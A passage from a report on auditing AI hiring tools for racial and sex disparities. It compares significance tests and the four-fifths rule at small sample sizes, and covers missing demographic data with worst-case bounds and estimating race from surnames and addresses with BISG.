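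### The z-test, Fisher's exact test and mid-P

A significance test asks how often a tool that treats the groups equally would produce a result at least as bad as the observed one. This probability is the p-value. The test needs only the applicants whose race the firm knows:

| | Advanced | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| White applicants | 90 | 210 | 300 |
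| Total | 100 | 240 | 340 |

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the auditor flags a disadvantage to Black applicants when the one-sided p-value for that disadvantage is below 2.5%.

The z-test is the one from the last section, which assumes a single selection rate for both groups. Here the totals put that rate at 100 out of 340, or 29.4%, so the standard error of the gap is:

√( 0.294 × 0.706 × (1/40 + 1/300) ) ≈ 0.077

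The observed gap is five points, or 0.65 standard errors. Since 25.7% of the area under a normal curve lies beyond that point, the p-value is 25.7%.

Fisher's exact test doesn't use a normal curve. It takes the totals in the table as fixed and asks what would happen if somebody put all 340 names in a hat and drew 100 of them to advance. The probability that exactly k of the 100 are Black is:

C(40, k) × C(300, 100 − k) / C(340, 100)

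C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The formula gives 12.3% for exactly ten Black applicants. Adding the probabilities for zero to nine brings the p-value to 32.6%.

Lancaster's mid-P correction counts only half the probability of the observed result. That probability is 12.3%, so the p-value falls by about 6.1 percentage points, from 32.6% to 26.5%, close to the z-test's.

The firm easily passes all three tests, but they can give different results closer to the cut-off. If only six Black applicants had advanced, along with the same 90 White applicants, the p-value would have been 2.4% by the z-test, 2.2% by mid-P and 3.2% by Fisher's test. The first two would flag the tool, but Fisher's test would flag it only if five or fewer Black applicants advanced.

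Fisher's test is conservative, meaning that it raises fewer false alarms than its stated level allows, because applicants come in whole numbers and the p-value moves in jumps. Here it is 3.2% if six Black applicants advance and 1.3% if five do, so the test can flag a disparity at the 2.5% level only when five or fewer advance. A fair tool that advances 30% of each group would produce that result in only 0.9% of years. Because this is below the 2.5% allowed, the test is less able to find real disparities.

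Mitratech, a compliance software company that recommends mid-P, also objects that Fisher's test is strictly correct only if both sets of totals are fixed in advance. A firm may decide beforehand to interview 100 people, but it doesn't decide how many Black people will apply. Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about how much this matters. For a small firm, the jumps in the p-value are probably the more serious problem.

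The table compares the rules at our firm, assuming that 90 White applicants advance. The four-fifths rule's false alarm rate is slightly lower than the 22% above because the White count no longer varies.

| Rule | Flags the tool if this many Black applicants or fewer advance | Flags a fair tool | Passes a tool with a true ratio of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | 9 | 20% | 32% |
| z-test or mid-P | 6 | 2.4% | 76% |
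| Fisher's exact test | 5 | 0.9% | 87% |

The z-test flags 24% of the tools with a ratio of 0.70, slightly more than the power formula's 20%, because the formula approximates whole-number counts of people with a smooth curve.

Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several tests by simulation and found that all had low power on small samples. They judged significance testing to be of limited value there. The z-test did reasonably well except on extremely small samples, and they advised against Fisher's test. Biddle and Morris (2011), in *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test*, found that mid-P outperformed Fisher's test across a wide range of typical conditions. It also controlled false alarms better than the z-test on very small samples, though sometimes with slightly less power. Mid-P therefore seems the best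 default for a firm like ours, but using it instead of the z-test would change nothing in the table.

A common recommendation is to apply the four-fifths rule first and then a significance test to whatever it flags. Roth and colleagues found that this removed many of the false alarms in their simulations. At our firm, every result that fails the z-test also fails the four-fifths rule, so using both is the same as using the z-test alone. Compared with the four-fifths rule alone, this lowers the false alarm rate from 20% to 2.4%, but it raises the share of tools with a true ratio of 0.70 that pass from 32% to 76%.

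### Small numbers in the Guidelines

The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of questions and answers from the agencies behind the 1978 Guidelines, explains how to handle small numbers. In one example, an employer selects three of 20 men and one of ten women. The impact ratio is 0.67, but the agencies would not infer adverse impact from four selections without other information, such as rates over a longer period.

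In another example, an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and three of 20 Black applicants, so the rates are 20% and 15% and the ratio is 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a White one, the rates would have been 20% for Black applicants and 18.75% for White applicants. The agencies considered it generally inappropriate to act when one different hire would give the disadvantaged group the higher rate, but they would treat a lower rate that persisted over time as adverse impact. Auditors still check whether one different hire would reverse the rates in this way.

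The check would not help our firm. Suppose its tool had advanced nine of the 40 Black applicants, or 22.5%, and 30% of the White applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. Advancing one more Black applicant and one fewer White applicant would raise the Black rate to 25% and lower the White rate to 29.7%. The Black rate would still be lower, so the flag would stand. One person in a group of 40 changes its rate by 2.5 points, but at a White rate of 30% the tool fails the four-fifths rule only if the gap exceeds six points. At that White rate, the check can therefore cancel a flag only for groups of fewer than 18 people.

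Some practitioners use a more lenient version, in which they add one minority hire and subtract one majority hire before applying the four-fifths rule. The firm would then pass, with a ratio of 0.84. This version flags the tool only when eight or fewer Black applicants advance. It flags 11% of fair tools and passes 47% of tools with a true ratio of 0.70. Both rates fall between those of the plain four-fifths rule and the z-test.

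For large numbers the agencies took the opposite approach. If an arrest-record check disqualified 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of White ones, the selection rates would be 90% and 96%, and their ratio of 0.94 would easily pass the four-fifths rule. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the national sample was large and Hispanic applicants were two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

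The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which monitored hiring by federal contractors, described its rules on a page last updated in 2019. It used the z-test for pools of 30 or more people and counted a result of 2.0 standard errors or more as significant. For smaller pools, it used Fisher's test with a 2.5% cut-off. It generally would not pursue a ratio below 0.8 unless the disparity was also statistically and practically significant.

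Switching tests at 30 people can remove a flag even when the disparity grows. In a pool of 26 White applicants, of whom 15 advance, and four Black applicants, none of whom do, the z-test gives 2.15, which is a flag. With one fewer rejected White applicant, the White selection rate rises from 58% to 60%, which slightly widens the disparity, but the pool has 29 people, so Fisher's test applies. Its p-value is 4.2%, which is not a flag. DCI Consulting describes an additional condition for using Fisher's test, fewer than five people in each subgroup. Under that version, the z-test would apply to both pools.

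If six Black applicants advanced at our firm, the z-test would give 1.98, which is significant by the usual cut-off of 1.96 but not by the agency's 2.0.

These federal rules have lost much of their force. The agency's authority over race and sex in contractors' hiring came from Executive Order 11246, which the law firm Seyfarth notes is no longer in effect. NT Lakis reports in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* that the federal government's personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations on 31 July 2026. The firm expects the change to have limited practical effect on private employers.

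### More groups, more false alarms

So far the firm has compared two groups, but an audit under New York City's law also covers combinations of sex and race. The categories come from a federal form that lists seven for race and ethnicity, so there can be 14 combined groups. Comparing each of the others with the most selected group takes 13 tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false alarm rate, a fair tool would fail at least one of them 49% of the time. They are not quite independent, because they share a reference group, but the risk is still much higher than 5%.

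The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 13 tests, a result must be 2.89 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 1.96. If the auditor applied that threshold to the comparison between our 40 Black and 300 White applicants, the z-test would flag the tool only when three or fewer Black applicants advanced. It would catch 2% of tools with a true ratio of 0.70, down from 24%.

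Dividing by the highest observed rate also distorts the ratios. The highest rate in a given year is often high by chance, and the auditor divides every other group's rate by it. In the city's worked example, the four Pacific Islander and Native Hawaiian men could have changed every other group's ratio in this way.

Suppose a firm has four groups of 40 applicants each year, and its tool gives every applicant a 30% chance of advancing. By chance, the group with the highest rate will advance at 37.5% on average and the other three at about 27.5%, so their rates will typically be about 0.73 of the highest. At least one group will fall below 0.8 in about nine years out of ten, even though the tool treats all four identically.

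Greenberg calculated how many applicants each group needs, when up to ten groups have the same true selection rate, for the expected lowest observed rate to reach four-fifths of the expected highest. At a selection rate of 30%, a normal approximation gives about 60 applicants per group for two groups, 200 for four and 450 for ten, and few small firms have 450 applicants in every racial group.

The agencies behind the 1978 Guidelines limited the number of comparisons by not asking employers to compare combined groups, such as Black women and White men. They thought a procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have one against a subgroup. Later research has weakened that assumption. *Gender Shades*, a study of facial analysis software cited by Ferrara and colleagues, found accuracy gaps between groups defined by both sex and skin color. New York City therefore has a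 good reason to require comparisons of combined groups, but at a small firm most of the resulting ratios will be noise.

### Size-adaptive testing

Ferrara and colleagues propose a method that chooses the test according to the amount of data. It compares each group's selection rate with that of everyone outside the group, rather than with that of the group whose rate happened to be highest. The auditor counts the people advanced and rejected inside the group, and the people advanced and rejected outside it. If each of these four counts is at least 30, the method uses the Wald test, a standard large-sample test that checks whether a confidence interval around the gap between the two rates includes zero.

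If any cell has a count below 30, the method switches to a Bayesian estimate. This starts from a prior, an assumption about the probabilities of the four cells made before seeing any data. The default is a flat prior, which treats every combination of the four probabilities as equally likely. The auditor updates the prior with the counts, draws thousands of plausible sets of probabilities from the result and calculates the gap for each. The middle 95% of these gaps form a credible interval, and the method flags the group if the interval excludes zero.

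Our firm's smallest cell is the ten Black applicants who advanced, so we use the Bayesian version. The flat prior has the same effect as adding one advanced and one rejected applicant to each group, which makes the Black rate 11 out of 42, or 26%. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 17 points against Black applicants to 11 points in their favor. The standard interval runs from 19 points against them to nine in their favor, so the uncertainty is about the same with either method.

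The method makes a bigger difference for tiny groups. When everyone in a group gets the same result, p(1 − p) is zero, and the standard formula treats the group's rate as if it were known exactly. Ferrara and colleagues found this in census data on income, where one combination of race, age and sex had only two people in the test set. The standard interval ran from 20.4 to 19.2 points below everyone else, while the Bayesian interval ran from 19 points below to 49 points above. Bootstrapping, which Choi and colleagues recommend when more data is unavailable, gave the same narrow interval as the standard formula, because resampling two identical outcomes always produces two identical outcomes.

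The paper tested how many people a cell needs before the standard test is reliable. Across all subgroups and 20 random splits of the census data, the method reported 1,159 violations when it used the standard test on cells with as few as one person. The number settled at about 1,097 once the minimum reached 20, so a minimum of 30 is cautious. Requiring 30 people per cell is also much stricter than the contractor agency's minimum of 30, which counts the whole applicant pool. At a selection rate of 25%, our firm would need 120 Black applicants, three years' worth, before it had 30 who advanced.

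The prior matters a great deal for very small groups. For the group of two people in the census data, a prior based on the training data lowered the upper end of the interval from 49 points to between zero and four, depending on the prior's weight. Even a flat prior is a modeling choice, as the paper acknowledges. The method also tests each group separately at the chosen level, so an auditor who runs it on 14 groups still has to correct for 14 chances of a false alarm.

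One study compared a size-adaptive test with a fixed threshold of ten points, using predictions of which criminal defendants would reoffend. For one small group, the fixed threshold found a violation in roughly half of the random splits of the data, while the size-adaptive test found none. Consistent results are better than arbitrary ones, but a test with very little power will consistently find nothing whether or not the model is biased.

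As the last section showed, a tool that rejects 70% of applicants can't produce a significant disparity against a group of ten, even if it rejects all of them. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the region below the resolution limit a "no-power zone". Above the limit, a test can detect a disparity but may be unlikely to. If the tool's true rejection rate for a group of 11 is 90%, it will reject all 11, the only significant result, in just 31% of years.

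With small groups, it is also harder to show that a selective tool excludes a group than that it favors one. If a tool advances 30% of people overall, the chance that it advances all four members of a group is 0.8%, which is statistically significant. An audit could therefore show that this tool favors a group of four, but not that it shuts out a group of ten. Selective tools are common in hiring, and their audits are worst at detecting exclusion, the harm that the law was written to prevent.

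### The case against a fixed threshold, and for a rough one

Raghavan and Kim argue in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024) that developers and auditors have treated the four-fifths rule as more authoritative than it has ever been. Courts have generally refused to treat it as the legal test, and a ratio below 0.8 may not be enough to start a disparate-impact case when the sample is small.

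They also object that the rule ignores sample size. In their example, two firms each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, but the first has 100 applicants of each sex and the second has ten. Both fail the rule with a ratio of 0.67, but if the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed for disadvantaging men instead. They rightly call the disparity at the first firm clearly more meaningful, but it is only 1.63 standard errors from zero, so the firm would pass a z-test at the 5% level.

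The rule's result also depends on how selective the employer is. An employer that hires 2% of White applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails, with a ratio of 0.75. An employer that hires 90% of White applicants and 73% of Black applicants passes, with a ratio of 0.81, although its Black applicants are 2.7 times as likely to be rejected as its White applicants.

They worry more that developers will use such measures as targets. A developer can remove data attributes and rebuild a model until it passes, without finding out why the disparity arose. A model that selects people at random will also pass, given enough data. Developers can also add well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the test set, which raises that group's selection rate, or use a smaller test set, which makes a disparity less likely to be statistically significant.

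A vendor can game a significance test by using a small sample, but this doesn't work against the four-fifths rule. Testing a biased tool on 40 Black applicants instead of 400 improves its chances of passing a z-test. If the tool is fair, the smaller sample raises its risk of failing the four-fifths rule from almost nothing to about one in five, which gives honest vendors a reason to collect more data.

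Raghavan and Kim want to keep comparisons of selection rates. The comparisons need no record of who was qualified, so biased performance ratings can't distort them. They can also lead firms to look for another model that is just as accurate and has less adverse impact, and research suggests that such models often exist. In court, the comparisons are a reasonable place to start if judges apply them flexibly.

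In their questions and answers on the Guidelines, the agencies gave another reason for a rough threshold, which is that when an employer selects few people, a significance test will probably fail to confirm even a large real difference. The table for our firm supports this. The four-fifths rule flags 68% of tools with a true ratio of 0.70, while the z-test flags 24% and Fisher's test 13%.

Whether that is worth a false alarm rate of 20% depends on what a flag leads to. Under the Guidelines it leads to a validation study, which is expensive enough that employers have tried to avoid one. Our firm would do better to reread the files of its rejected Black applicants and a similar number of White ones, which might take a day or two. If a flag leads only to that, a false alarm one year in five is tolerable.

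If the EEOC completes its plan to rescind the Guidelines, small firms may lose the four-fifths rule, the more sensitive of the two tests. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that disparate-impact liability would remain. Courts would still ask whether a disparity is statistically significant, and at a firm with 40 Black applicants it usually won't be, even when the tool is biased.

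## When race and sex are unknown for many applicants

The auditor has so far tested only the 340 of the firm's 400 applicants who stated their race. The other 60 outnumber the 40 applicants known to be Black, and knowing the race of those 60 could change the verdict more than the choice between a z-test and Fisher's test.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), collected 116 bias audits published under New York City's law and found that 83% were missing the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

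### Why the answers are missing

Some applicants choose not to report their race or sex, perhaps because they fear that an employer will use the information against them or because they regard their race as private. The EEOC (2026) cites both reasons in a proposed rule on demographic reports, along with employers' reasons for not wanting to classify people, such as staff morale and the risk of lawsuits. Other applicants fit none of the categories. In the late 1970s, for example, the federal definition of "American Indian" began to require tribal affiliation or community recognition as well as descent.

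Some employers never ask applicants their race or sex. When the EEOC introduced its EEO-1 report in 1966, it told employers to judge their workers' race by looking at them and discouraged direct questions. It did not announce that it preferred employees to identify themselves until 2005. Employers can't see people who apply online, so the applicant's own answer is usually the only record. The alternative is to infer race from names and addresses, which introduces errors.

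Most firms with fewer than 100 employees are exempt from filing the EEO-1, the federal report on employees' race and sex, so a firm that hires 20 people a year may well never have filed one. Even if it had, the report would not supply the missing data, because it covers only staff, and a selection rate also requires a count of the applicants the firm rejected.

On 21 July 2026 the commission voted two to one to propose abolishing the report (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The public could comment until 24 August. The commission argues that having the counts tempts employers to correct imbalances by making decisions based on race, and that the categories are arbitrary. It also thinks that collecting the counts from every large employer, whether or not anybody has complained, may violate the constitutional guarantee of equal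 protection. It has paid contractors more than $18 million over five years to collect this and similar reports.

The commission also warns that an employer whose numbers look balanced may wrongly conclude that it has complied with the law. Critics of bias audits make the same point, and they are right, because an employer can discriminate and still have a balanced workforce. But an employer without the numbers could be just as mistaken and would be less likely to find out. The commission could still demand records while investigating a complaint, though a firm that never asked its applicants about race would have no race data to hand over.

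Constangy's *The Big Ten* also lists the commission's separate plan to drop the record-keeping requirements tied to the 1978 Guidelines. That plan would affect bias audits more directly. The Guidelines call for even small employers to count their applicants by sex and, where appropriate, by race.

State law fills part of the gap. Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein (2026), in *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*, note that Massachusetts, Illinois and California have their own reporting rules. From July 2027, Colorado will collect the federal report's figures, but only from employers with at least 100 workers, even if the federal government stops collecting them.

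Prudent legal advice for employers who still want demographic data is to make answering voluntary, keep the answers out of employment decisions and have lawyers supervise the audit so that the results are privileged. But some applicants will leave voluntary questions blank, and applicants never see the results of a privileged audit.

### What European law allows

In the European Union, the main obstacle is data protection law, which treats racial or ethnic origin as a special category of personal data, like health or religion. Organizations may process such data only on certain grounds. Sex is not a special category, so firms can record it more easily.

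The EU's AI Act, in its original 2024 form, allowed providers of high-risk AI systems (the companies that develop them) to use special-category data to detect and correct bias. Hiring tools are in the high-risk category, so the permission covered a hiring tool's vendor but not the employer using it.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, extended the permission to deployers. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a deployer's actions can also cause bias. The new Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers providers and deployers of AI systems that are not high-risk.

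The processing must be "strictly necessary", and the firm must be unable to do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data. The firm must secure the data, document who has access and keep it from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The European Commission had proposed the looser standard of "necessary", according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the Council and the Parliament insisted on the stricter one. Europe's data protection authorities had also asked for the stricter standard in January, National Law Review reports.

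Small firms would find these conditions hard to meet. Our firm has about a 20% chance of detecting an impact ratio of 0.70, so it could hardly argue that recording race is strictly necessary to detect bias. It needs about five years of applicant data for a useful audit, and the deletion rule could stop it from keeping the data that long. New York City requires an outside auditor, but the ban on access by other parties, read literally, would keep the data from that auditor.

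Article 4a doesn't require anyone to test for bias. Vendors of hiring tools will have to look for it under the act's rules for high-risk systems, but Cuatrecasas notes that the Omnibus postponed those rules to 2 December 2027. Article 4a also doesn't require applicants to answer demographic questions, so a European audit would have missing data too.

### Harmless blanks and misleading ones

Missing answers do the least damage when they are unrelated to both race and the tool's decision. Statisticians call such data missing completely at random. If a software fault had erased 60 answers at random, about seven would have been from Black applicants and 53 from White applicants, and both selection rates would still be right on average. The firm would lose only some precision. With all 400 answers and the same selection rates, the confidence interval for its impact ratio would run from 0.50 to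 1.40 instead of 0.47 to 1.46.

To see when blanks do more damage, it helps to use odds. A group's odds of advancing are the number of its applicants who advance divided by the number who do not. The audit counts only those who answered, so for each group:

observed odds = true odds × (share of advanced applicants who answered ÷ share of rejected applicants who answered)

If a group's advancing and rejected applicants are equally likely to answer the question, the audit gets the group's selection rate right on average, even if the group answers much less often than others. Suppose Black applicants are twice as likely as White applicants to leave the question blank, whether or not they advance. The audit can then count fewer Black applicants, which reduces its power, but the blanks don't bias the impact ratio.

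The impact ratio becomes biased when whether applicants report their race and sex is related to whether they advance. For example, a firm might ask again at the interview, so that everyone who advanced has answered but only half of those rejected have. The observed odds of advancing then double in both groups. A tool with true selection rates of 30% and 21% would appear to advance 46% and 35%, and its impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.75. If only a tenth of the rejected applicants had answered, the ratio would be 0.90 and the tool would pass.

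Most applicants answer the questions about race and sex before the tool scores them, so its decision can't be why an answer is missing. But missing answers and rejections can have a common cause. People who apply through a job board may never see the firm's form, and their résumés may also be a worse match for the job. If Black applicants are more likely than White ones to apply through job boards, many of the people with missing answers will be rejected Black applicants, and the impact ratio will make the tool look fairer than it is. If the best-qualified Black applicants hide their race because they expect discrimination, the ratio will make the tool look less fair than it is.

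The firm can't tell from its own records which of these has happened. Suppose 20 of the 60 applicants with blank forms are Black, and the tool advanced 18 of the 60. That is 30%, about the same as for everybody else, so nothing looks wrong. If two of the 20 Black applicants advanced, the tool advanced 12 of 60 Black applicants and 106 of 340 White applicants overall, and the true ratio is 0.64. If eight of them advanced, the tool advanced 18 of 60 Black applicants and 100 of 340 White applicants, and the true ratio is 1.02. The firm would publish 0.83 in both cases.

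### Worst-case bounds

An auditor who doesn't want to guess can work out the lowest and highest selection rates that the blanks allow. Gerchick and colleagues do this by assigning every unknown applicant to one group. Call the group's known applicants a, the number of them who advanced s, and the number of unknown applicants x. The rate is lowest if the tool rejected all x of them and highest if it advanced them all:

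s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

For our firm's Black applicants, a is 40, s is 10 and x is 60, so their selection rate is between 10% (10 of 100) and 70% (70 of 100). Dividing by the White rate of 30% gives an impact ratio between 0.33 and 2.33. At the upper end, Black applicants would be the most selected group, so the city's method would divide by their rate instead and give White applicants a ratio of 0.43.

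The gap between a group's lowest and highest possible rates is x / (a + x), so the same 60 blanks widen the range much more for a small group than for a large one. The Black rate has a range of 60 points, and the White rate has a range of 17, from 25% to 42%.

It takes very few blanks to put a pass in doubt. If R is the group's measured impact ratio, its lower bound falls below 0.8 when the number of blanks exceeds:

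a × (R / 0.8 − 1)

For our firm this is 1.7, so two blank forms would be enough. Even for a group that the tool advanced as often as the most selected group, the lower bound would fall below 0.8 if the number of blank forms were just over a quarter of the group's size.

A larger sample doesn't reduce the uncertainty from missing answers if people keep leaving the question blank at the same rate. With ten times as many applicants of every kind, including 600 who leave it blank, the firm's confidence interval would narrow to 0.70–1.00, but the bounds would still be 0.33 and 2.33.

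The bounds are too wide to serve as a best estimate because each end requires a very unlikely coincidence. The ratio is 0.33 only if all 60 applicants of unknown race are Black and the tool rejected every one of them. If each Black applicant has a 25% chance of advancing, the probability of rejecting all 60 is about 1 in 30 million.

An auditor can narrow the range by using what the firm knows or by making milder assumptions. The table assumes, as before, that 18 of the unknown applicants advanced. Each ratio is the Black rate divided by the White rate, after accounting for the effect of the unknown applicants on both.

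| What the auditor knows or assumes about the 60 | Black selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% to 70% | 0.33 to 2.33 |
| 18 advanced | 12% to 48% | 0.36 to 1.83 |
| 7 are Black and 53 White | 21% to 36% | 0.53 to 1.42 |
| 7 are Black and 53 White, and 18 advanced | 21% to 36% | 0.70 to 1.26 |
| Same racial mix and selection rates as those who answered | 25% | 0.83 |

The second row requires no assumptions about the missing people, because the firm's records show how many advanced. The fourth row is probably the most useful for a small firm, but it assumes that Black and White applicants are equally likely to leave the question blank. If 20 of the 60 were Black instead of seven, the range would widen to 0.52–1.76. Only the last row gives a single number, because it assumes that the blanks don't matter.

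### What 116 published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published under New York City's law from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so a team of six spent hundreds of hours searching employers' career pages, auditors' websites and search engines. They saved permanent copies because some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They collected 44 reports from 31 organizations. The reports contained 116 audits, counting each combination of organization, vendor, year, auditor, tool and job as one.

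The researchers copied the figures into a single dataset, partly with software and partly by hand, and checked every entry against the original. They recorded auditors' substantial errors as published, such as selection rates that didn't match the counts in the same table. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Since employers largely decide whether the law applies to them, the tools with published audits may not be typical of those in use.

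In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Audits compare many small groups, which often produce low ratios by chance, so the 53% figure doesn't mean that half of the tools are biased. When Gerchick and colleagues analyzed each tool's results separately by sex, by race and by the two combined, only 23% of these sets of results included a ratio below 0.8.

None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women overall, where the groups tend to be large. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the tool advanced a non-White group at less than four-fifths of a White group's rate. The other 59% showed no clear pattern in which group did worse, as one would expect if many of the low ratios were noise.

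For audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, they calculated worst-case bounds on the impact ratios by dividing each group's lowest and highest possible rates by the published rate of the most selected group. The lower bound was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. That share fell to 28% under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones. By their method, our firm's lower bound is 0.33 in the worst case and 0.71 under the milder assumption, so it would count towards both figures.

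Both percentages are shares of ratios that could be failures given the published data, including ratios already below 0.8. They are not estimates of how many tools would fail if everybody had answered. The 70% also depends heavily on the number of blanks, since it would include ratios from a tool with equal selection rates wherever the blanks exceeded a quarter of a group's size. For Native Hawaiian and Native American applicants, whose numbers were often tiny or zero, even a few blanks meant that the ratio could take almost any value.

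Gerchick and colleagues preferred the wide bounds because they require the fewest assumptions, though they conceded that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. Their review of research on demographic data collection also suggested that the milder assumption was unlikely to hold. I still find the 28% more informative, because it doesn't depend on all the missing people belonging to one group.

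Neither calculation uses the tool's decisions about the unknown applicants, because the city's rule requires auditors to publish how many there were but not how many of them advanced. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish selection rates for these applicants, along with bounds on every ratio. This would take almost no work, since the decisions are already on file. At our firm it would narrow the range only a little, because 18 of the 60 unknown applicants advanced. If the tool had rejected all 60, the ratio could not have been higher than 1.00, and the firm would have known that its tool had not favored Black applicants that year.

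### Groups below 2% of the data

Gerchick and colleagues found that the groups most often missing from the impact ratios under the city's 2% provision were "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander" and "American Indian or Alaska Native". They also cite the earlier *Null Compliance*, which found that a fifth of 386 impact ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

The exclusion is sensible because without it, a handful of people with a high selection rate could become the standard for everybody else. But auditors disagree about how to choose the comparison group. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. In one of these, the auditor seems to have divided by the highest rate among groups above 2%, so a smaller group with a higher rate had a ratio above 1.

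The 2% threshold is flawed because it is based on a group's share of the pool instead of its size. NYU Langone Health could leave out a group of 7,000, which is more than enough to detect an impact ratio of 0.90, while our firm would have to publish a ratio for a group of nine. A minimum group size would instead require a ratio for the group of 7,000 and exempt the group of nine.

An auditor is also more likely to exclude a group whose members often leave the race question blank. Suppose that 24 of 1,000 applicants, or 2.4%, are Native American. If half of them leave the question blank and a tenth of everybody else does, the firm has 12 on record, about 1.3% of the applicants whose race it knows. The auditor may then leave them out, although their actual share of applicants is above the threshold.

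## Inferring race or sex from names and addresses

The firm doesn't know the race of 60 of its applicants, but it has their names and addresses. In the United States, both are clues to race. More than 87% of people named Washington are Black and almost 98% of people named Yoder are White, according to the Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017). An auditor can use these clues to estimate each person's race, instead of allowing for every possibility as in the worst-case bounds.

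The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed in the late 2000s. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator of lenders, later adopted it. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* explains that car lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so checking their loans for discrimination requires an estimate of it. The method supported a $98 million case against a large car lender, and critics have disputed its accuracy since.

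### From a surname and an address to a probability

Suppose one of the 60 applicants is named Williams and lives in tract 020100 of Autauga County, Alabama. A tract is a census area of a few thousand people. The surname shares below are from the 2010 census, as republished by the website NameCensus. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018), a study of mortgage lending, gives the tract's shares, also from 2010, as an example.

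| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| People named Williams | 47.68% | 45.75% |
| Adults in the tract | 10% | 86% |
| US population, 2010 | 12.2% | 63.7% |
| Surname share × tract share ÷ US share | 0.391 | 0.618 |
| Probability for this applicant | 39% | 61% |

The fourth row applies Bayes' rule, which combines separate pieces of evidence about the same question. It divides by the national share because the surname figures already reflect that most Americans are White, so the address should add only the difference between the tract and the country. The tract's White share is 1.35 times the national figure, and its Black share is 0.82 times. The last row rescales the two results to add to 100%. Including the other racial groups would take away only a point or two.

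Based on surname alone, this applicant is slightly more likely to be Black than White. Adding the address shifts the odds to about three to two in favor of White. If the applicant lived in a tract that was 60% Black and 35% White, the probability of being Black would be 90%. A person named Smith in Autauga County would have a 17% probability of being Black.

Multiplying the evidence from surname and address is correct only if the two are independent within each racial group. Among Black Americans, for instance, people named Williams must be as likely as anyone else to live in a given place. This assumption fails when relatives share a surname and live near each other, as they often do. It can also fail when a racial category is broad. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) note that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely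 than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern states, because the census category combines people of Indian, Chinese, Filipino and many other origins.

The figures are also imperfect. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* covers only the 156,621 surnames that occurred at least 100 times, and the bureau adds noise to the counts to protect privacy. Someone with a rarer surname gets an estimate based on address alone. Job applicants also aren't a random sample of their neighbors. If an employer recruits through a historically Black college, the tract's figures will understate the number of Black applicants. McCartan and colleagues therefore advise replacing the national racial shares with those of the people under study, when the analyst knows them.

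A recent variant of BISG needs no surname table. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) starts from lists of names typical of each racial group, which a language model can write. It clusters similar names, then estimates each group's share of them by comparing where people with those names live with where each group lives. This comparison is essential because a list can mislead on its own. The list of Asian surnames included "Lee", for example, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. The variant was about as accurate as ordinary BISG on American voter files, and it also worked on Lebanon's voter registry, where no surname table existed. It still assumes that names and places are independent within each group.

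McCartan and colleagues tested ordinary BISG in North Carolina, where voters report their race when they register. With tract data, the group BISG rated most likely was correct for 78.5% of voters. That is only somewhat better than labeling everyone White, which would have been correct for 71%.

### Labels or fractions

An auditor can use these probabilities in two ways. Thresholding assigns people to a single group. It can use each person's most likely group, which would count the applicant named Williams as White, or it can include only people whose probability for one group exceeds a cut-off such as 80%, which would leave Williams out. Weighting divides each person among the groups, so Williams would count as 0.39 of a Black applicant and 0.61 of a White one. A group's weighted selection rate is the sum of its probabilities among the people who advanced, divided by the sum among all applicants.

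Thresholding distorts the impact ratio because the people with the wrong label bring their own group's selection rate with them. Suppose that a tool advances 30% of White applicants and 21% of Black applicants, a true ratio of 0.70, and that 30% of the people labeled Black are in fact White. The group labeled Black then advances at:

0.7 × 21% + 0.3 × 30% = 23.7%

If everyone labeled White really is White, the measured ratio is 23.7 divided by 30, or 0.79, while the true ratio is 0.70. More data would not correct this error, because a million applicants would give a very narrow confidence interval around 0.79 that excludes 0.70.

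Errors in the White group shrink the disparity further. Chasalow and colleagues derive a simple formula for two groups:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of "Black" labels that are wrong − share of "White" labels that are wrong)

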